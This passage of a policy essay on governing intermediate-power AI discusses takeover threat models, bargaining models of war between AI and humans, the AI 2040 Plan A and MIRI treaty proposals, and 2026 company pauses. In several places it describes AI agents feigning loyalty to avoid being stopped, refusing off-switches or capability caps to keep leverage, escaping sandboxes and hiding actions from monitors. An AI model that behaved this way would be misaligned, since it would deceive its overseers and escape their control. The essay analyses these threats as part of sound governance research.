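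Regulatory powers that take effect only when tests show a system has reached intermediate power are also limited by the weaknesses of those tests. An agency that waited for clear proof could spend most of the intermediate period arguing about the results, so the trigger would have to be cautious and allow the agency to act on weaker evidence.

### Is it already too late at parity?

A more pessimistic view than that of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is that people would lose control as soon as agents matched the best human groups at strategy. Such an agent would understand that people could still stop it, so it would appear loyal or harmless. Because it would need people to do physical work for months or years, it would also try to keep them from uniting against it. Meanwhile, people would gladly build the robots that would replace them, and the outcome would be settled before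 any open conflict began.

If this is right, the upper part of the intermediate tier isn't controllable at all, and rules for systems there would come too late.

One reply is that matching any single opponent is very different from matching all of them. Suppose an agent has an even chance of beating each of ten organisations, and has to beat all ten in separate contests. Its chance of success is about one in a thousand:

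0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Large companies are in a similar position. Many could ruin a smaller rival or outspend a regulator in court, but none could defeat every government, court and competitor at once.

The calculation understates the risk, though, because an agent that won the first contest would have more money and computers for the second. Ten organisations would also provide much less protection if they didn't realise they had a common enemy. The Australian government, for example, didn't know it was in a contest during the Medicare breach.

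Parity with the best human groups therefore looks like a poor threshold. Carlsmith's test, whether AI has a realistic option of disempowering humanity given the precautions in place, is better because it accounts for how well people have prepared, but it is harder to apply. A regulator who can't tell exactly when a system meets it would have to set the limit well below the best estimate. That would narrow the usable part of the middle tier and leave even less time to act.

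### Are near-equals more likely to fight?

Keeping AI systems at intermediate power could also be dangerous, because wars need two sides that each have a chance of winning. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humans, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He thinks that much weaker systems would pose little risk, and that much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants.

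He starts from a standard model in which war is puzzling. Two sides have to divide some resources with a total value of 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. If the AI side wins with probability *p*, then fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AIs and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. With an even chance of victory and 20% of the resources destroyed, it is worth 0.4 to each:

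0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

Any deal that gives the AIs between 0.4 and 0.6 is at least as good for both sides as fighting, so they should be able to agree on one.

Goldstein thinks three things could prevent such a deal. One is disagreement about who would win. Suppose the AIs put their chance of winning at 70%, while humans put it at 40%. The AIs won't accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and humans won't accept less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to share. Such disagreement is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and many people might refuse to believe that an AI could be a real opponent.

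A shift in power can also cause war. If humans expect AI to become much stronger, they have a reason to attack while they can still win. For example, suppose there is one unit to divide this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year gets both, minus the 20% that the war destroys. Humans have a 90% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year.

- **Fight now:** 0.9 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.44.
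- **Make peace:** at best, humans get everything this year. Next year the AIs won't accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves 0.28. The total is 1.28.

Humans would rather fight, even if the AIs offered them everything this year. A promise from the AIs wouldn't solve the problem, because they could break it once they were stronger. If the AIs expect humans to attack, they have a reason to attack first. Goldstein compares the situation to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could use it to build weapons.

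The third cause makes a war worse once it has started. Human armies sometimes limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines, or by sparing civilians in the hope that the enemy will do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be in the middle of our cities.

This is a good objection to any plan that lets intermediate systems keep growing quickly while people negotiate with them. It is a weaker objection to making policy for these systems, since most of Goldstein's remedies are such policies. He suggests measuring their military abilities better, limiting how fast their capabilities grow, and giving them a stake in peace through trade or a role in democratic institutions. In the example, if a cap on capabilities meant humans still had a 70% chance of winning next year, the AIs would accept as little as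 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Peace could then be worth up to 1.76 to humans, and humans would no longer want to attack.

However, a cap would be difficult to negotiate with the AIs themselves. Agreeing to an off-switch or a limit on self-improvement would weaken them in every later negotiation, so they would have reason to refuse. People could impose the cap much more easily before there were AIs able to object to it.

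The model also assumes that AI systems can act together as one side. Goldstein describes how this might start with strikes by AI workers, progress to pooling money, and eventually lead to something like a government. He thinks even loosely organised systems could wage a guerrilla war. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but not very well.

An AI far stronger than humanity might take what it wanted without much of a fight. That would be little better than a war, so a lower risk of war doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster. The risk of war is a reason to keep AI well below parity with humanity, but not to hurry past that point.

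### Can weak rules achieve enough?

The rules governments pass may be much weaker than the argument assumes. The three American state laws, for example, don't limit what developers build. If rules like these reduced the middle-tier risk by 0.01 instead of 0.1, their effect in the illustration would be 0.8 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.4. Policy would then have less effect on the middle tier than on the top tier, where the figure is 0.5.

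People who want a ban on superintelligence disagree about whether weaker laws are worth supporting. Such laws probably do little directly about misaligned AI. A company that has to publish a safety framework can publish an undemanding one, and a system clever enough to threaten humanity may be clever enough to pass a required test. Export controls on chips can slow foreign developers and gain some time, but most of the competitive pressure on American companies comes from other American companies.

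The better argument for weak rules is that they could lead to stricter ones. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports could reveal a frightening near miss, which might persuade a government to do more. To enforce any strict limit, officials would also need to know which companies can build advanced systems and where they keep their chips. A modest law can let them start collecting that information years earlier.

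It is unclear whether weak laws lead to strong ones. Psychologists have studied the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. Politicians who have just passed an AI law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that rules not explicitly aimed at existential risk can make it harder to pass rules that are, although its author has since moved away from some of the post's views.

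*Radical Optionality* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that if governments accept that AI could soon change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, then virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth the cost. This is persuasive about cost, but it assumes that we know which measures improve the odds, and the two sides disagree about that.

In the invented numbers, the weak rule is worth 0.4 directly, and a strong one would be worth 4. If passing the weak rule makes the strong one ten percentage points more likely, the weak rule's total value doubles to 0.8, and if it makes the strong one ten points less likely, that value falls to zero. A fairly small political side effect therefore matters as much as the weak rule's direct effect.

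Lawmakers can improve those odds by choosing weak rules that a strict regime would need anyway. New York's requirement to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is a good example, because an agency that might have to order a shutdown can't wait for a yearly summary. Requiring companies to publish a framework with thresholds they choose themselves is less useful, because a regulator who later wanted to set a strict limit would have to start again.

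## Should development slow, stop in the middle tier, or stop before it?

The choice between slowing AI development and stopping it depends mostly on how long an international agreement could last, and on whether people could contain AI systems as capable as the best human experts. If an agreement could last for decades, governments could stop development almost at once. If it would probably collapse after ten years, they would need to use that time productively, perhaps with the help of quite powerful AI. Companies can slow down voluntarily without an agreement, but in 2026 they did so only for weeks at a time.

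### A pause at the level of top experts

The most detailed plan for stopping in the middle tier is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a story about what governments should do, in which the United States makes good choices and other countries pursue their own interests. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

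The story has four main stages:

- **2029:** The United States and China stop training new models for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies resume training under a limit on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate.
- **Mid-2030s:** The governments stop raising the limit when AI reaches the level of top human experts.
- **About 2040:** People trust the AI systems enough to lift the limit, and superintelligence follows.

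These dates are approximate. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, puts the second pause in the mid-2030s, while Kokotajlo also mentioned the late 2030s in his interview.

Kokotajlo thinks expert-level systems are weak enough to control with fairly ordinary techniques, but strong enough to double the size of the economy every year. Without a limit, the scenario's default forecast puts only two months between expert-level AI and superintelligence, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. Plan A would stretch those months into years so that the expert-level systems could work on alignment.

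The limit applies to what each system can do, but Plan A would run millions or billions of copies, many thinking much faster than people. A billion expert strategists would almost certainly outmatch any human organisation if they were free to act together, which would put them in the high-power tier. Plan A relies on confinement to prevent this. Guards would search people for storage devices, the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander says the safety argument rests mainly on these measures, because nobody would know at first whether the systems were aligned.

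This confinement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, because AI would be doing most of the work. Even if its weights stay inside the building, an AI workforce that runs most of the economy has many ways to influence the outside world.

### How inspectors would check the limit

Verification would begin with chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments could control where new ones go. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that the other country could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of them. A secret project with the other 1.5% would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as the licensed sites combined, and the group calculates that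 it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A crash programme might get the system working in 6 to 18 months. Until then, inspectors could check that the chips were switched off, though the shutdown would be expensive for everyone who uses them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, also finds workable ways to verify an agreement and says early investment could reduce the cost and the security risks.

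Inspectors can't tell how capable a model is just from knowing where the chips are. Plan A would therefore make companies publish their training methods and research, but not their models' weights. *total research transparency would be nice* supports this requirement because people could find out which practices are frightening and stop them. Regulators would still have to judge whether a particular model was too capable, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would most likely fail because they wrongly approved a dangerous one.

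Plan A has no numerical test for lifting the limit, but Alexander describes two standards of proof. Once people were very confident that the expert-level systems were aligned, they would give those systems control of things like nuclear weapons so that no human government could wreck the agreement. Moving on to superintelligence would require an alignment method that also works for superintelligence, ideally with a mathematical proof. If nobody found such a method, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

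### What if the deal collapses?

Plan A restrains software but lets companies keep building chips. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make a collapse far more dangerous. The scenario has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and another 100 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Suppose the explosion would have taken a year in 2030:

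- **Collapse in 2033:** 5² = 25 times faster, or about two weeks.
- **Collapse in 2040:** 5⁴ = 625 times faster, or about 14 hours.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept authorizing them. If either country cheated, both would lose their new computing power and return to roughly where they were before the deal.

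Davidson doubts that a country would go through with this. The threat of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centres, as it discourages nuclear attacks, because China would lose its own. China would also fall further behind. In 2040, it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much once both had lost their new data centres. Stopping the cheat from rebuilding would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

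Davidson would start by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly. A government can permit more chips later if that proves safer, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy them. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and smaller models with more sophisticated software may reason in ways people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and destruction are reliable.

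### Who would decide what is too dangerous?

In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace such bargaining with a procedure, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A country would hesitate to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disputes.

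Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even this loose arrangement would be better than the current situation. That may be true once both countries have signed, but it doesn't explain why they would sign. The same critic doubts that China would want to sign, since it trails the United States in AI by perhaps eight months but leads in batteries, robots and electricity. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, although he thought the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

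Plan A also raises a privacy problem, because governments could physically monitor nearly all AI use. The plan would guarantee that providers keep no record of use on computers equivalent to just 100,000 H100 chips. It would allow the equivalent of up to 100 billion chips, a million times as many, without that guarantee. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown.

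Séb Krier, who used to work on AI for the UK government, sees the whole of Plan A as central planning that gives states the tools of repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says he misread it, because each country would regulate its own private companies and the public could see the evidence behind each ban. It adds that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. The reply is right that Plan A has no global regulator, but publishing the evidence doesn't stop a government from abusing a new power to switch off computers.

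A president who wanted the plan couldn't impose it alone. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear the companies' objections. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own industry first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks that China would take the request more seriously and that some of the benefits would arrive sooner.

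### The case for stopping now

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes stopping development much earlier. Its draft treaty would postpone superintelligence until people could build it safely, potentially for decades. People could keep using today's AI systems, which are probably weak when they act alone, so the treaty would stop development at about the bottom of the middle tier.

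The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's V4-Pro took nearly ten times the banned amount in its main training run alone. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A smaller group could stay hidden, but it would be too slow to matter much. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them running perfectly would take about two years to reach the limit:

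10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

Limiting computation wouldn't be enough for a treaty meant to last decades. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold each year, the rate Aguirre cites, a developer could do about 9,500 times as much with the same computation after ten years (2.5¹⁰). The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as better training methods or ways to spread training over many small computers. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to find banned research.

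Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that more capable AI or new development methods could undermine it. They also accept that the political will doesn't yet exist, and suggest introducing the treaty in stages. Under the treaty, the world would forgo some useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. The treaty would also burden industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian government. They consider these drawbacks preferable to a race to superintelligence.

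The AI Futures Project takes an early stop seriously and calls it Plan S. The main reason it prefers Plan A is that treaties don't last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons, for example, fell apart after about thirty years. Suppose an AI treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

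If the treaty collapses, the race starts again, and the outcome then depends on how much safer the world has become in the meantime. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China start out wanting a deal. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computation heavily without making research public. Safety research progressed slowly because few people could work with the AI systems. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises were games run by people who favour Plan A, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence that it would happen.

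A secret project is also more dangerous if everyone else has stopped, because it can eventually overtake them. Under Plan A, the legal projects could move just fast enough to stay ahead, but they would also publish research that the secret project could use. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers tell each other. Kokotajlo was open to this, but worried that the public would find it harder to judge the risks.

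The two sides disagree less than their plans suggest. Kokotajlo's group says people should prefer an early stop if they expect an agreement to be stable and don't think more capable AI would help much with safety. In the version of Plan S that the group likes best, development would stop now and resume after several years of planning.

### Slowing down without a limit

Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved towards supporting a slowdown during 2026. In January, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that stopping, or even slowing substantially, was untenable because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. He hoped that denying those countries chips would give democracies a lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies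 on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

Neither essay sets a capability level at which everyone must stop. This avoids the difficulty of measuring one, but leaves open what would make a company slow down and for how long. The second step may also break competition law unless the government permits competitors to agree to limit what they develop.

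The pauses of 2026 show what companies did without such coordination:

| Pause | Trigger | Length | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for one kind of training, and longer for its largest planned run | Yes, the large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | 11 days | Yes, training resumed on 1 October |
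| Anthropic, November | No particular danger, although it had just met its threshold for automated AI research | Six weeks for early training of its next model | Not by early December, if the six weeks began with the announcement |

Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer while it improved its security.

OpenAI used the September pause to find out whether its agents could escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding from its monitors. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions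 from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

The pause therefore made the company safer, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. The pause also had little effect on the overall pace of development. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November results suggest, 11 days is about a tenth of one doubling, and even Anthropic's six weeks is less than half of one. Pauses this short can give a company time to fix a known weakness, but they don't leave much time for alignment research.

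A government could slow the whole industry without measuring capability. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. Companies would keep most of their income, and an inspector would only have to check what the chips were doing. But a company could report research as serving customers, and AI that serves customers can still become more powerful as people give it more access.

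### The case against all three

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to hold AI back. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic limits designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards, with little else to protect people if one of the safeguards failed.

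They prefer many overlapping defences, including better computer security, early warning systems, technical experts in government, protection for whistleblowers, and competition between developers. Most of these would help whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. The attack on Hugging Face gives this approach some support, because Hugging Face's own monitoring stopped the intruders after OpenAI's controls had failed to contain them. Krier similarly favours the trial and error that societies have always used, but makes an exception for a few risks such as biosecurity.

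That exception matters because trial and error works only when people survive their mistakes and have time to learn from them. Kokotajlo worries that attackers may have a lasting advantage with biological weapons, so better defences might not be enough. The case for resilience is strong for the harms that weak systems cause, but much weaker if AI could become strategically superhuman within months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, so their disagreement with Kokotajlo is largely about how fast AI will gain power in the real world.

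The US government opposes slowing down for a different reason. It sees AI as a source of national strength. On 26 September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI. This position rules out an American-led treaty for now and makes Amodei's second and third steps harder. Kokotajlo thinks a frightening incident could change politicians' minds. He says people in Washington are good at judging what is feasible today but poor at predicting what will be feasible in a few years.

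### What each policy needs to be true

| Policy | Measurement | Enforcement | Length of the middle period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's early stop | Training computation remains a fair guide to danger | Countries maintain the ban for decades and can detect secret research | Matters little, because development stops near its start |
| Plan A | Tests show when AI reaches expert level and whether it is aligned | Inspectors find nearly all chips, confinement works, and rivals are willing to destroy data centres | An agreement can stretch it from months to years |
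| Slowing without a limit | Developers and outside evaluators notice danger in time | Companies keep their promises, or a law makes them | Long enough for short delays to help |
| Resilience | Incident reports reveal which harms are growing | Ordinary regulators can keep up | Long enough for society to adapt, probably many years |

Plan A depends most on measurement. Its regulators would have to recognise expert-level AI before it went further, yet changing the harness alone raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. If regulators underestimated a model by that much, it could be well past the limit before anyone noticed. Governments could set a lower limit to allow for such errors, but the AI would then be less useful for alignment research, which is the main reason to stop so late.

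Compliance with MIRI's treaty would be much easier to measure, because inspectors could count chips with some confidence. But the treaty would be much harder to maintain, because governments would have to forgo a very profitable technology through several changes of leadership, and police ideas as well as machines. Anyone who thinks governments could keep this up for thirty years has little reason to take the additional risk of building expert-level AI first.

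Davidson's point about chips also applies to the choice between these two plans, because a government that stops early can resume later, whereas one that builds a billion expert-level systems and then changes its mind has to shut down most of its economy. Both plans need a register of chips, equipment to monitor data centres, and officials who understand AI. A government could start on all three before choosing a plan. The register would also let it enforce a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research.
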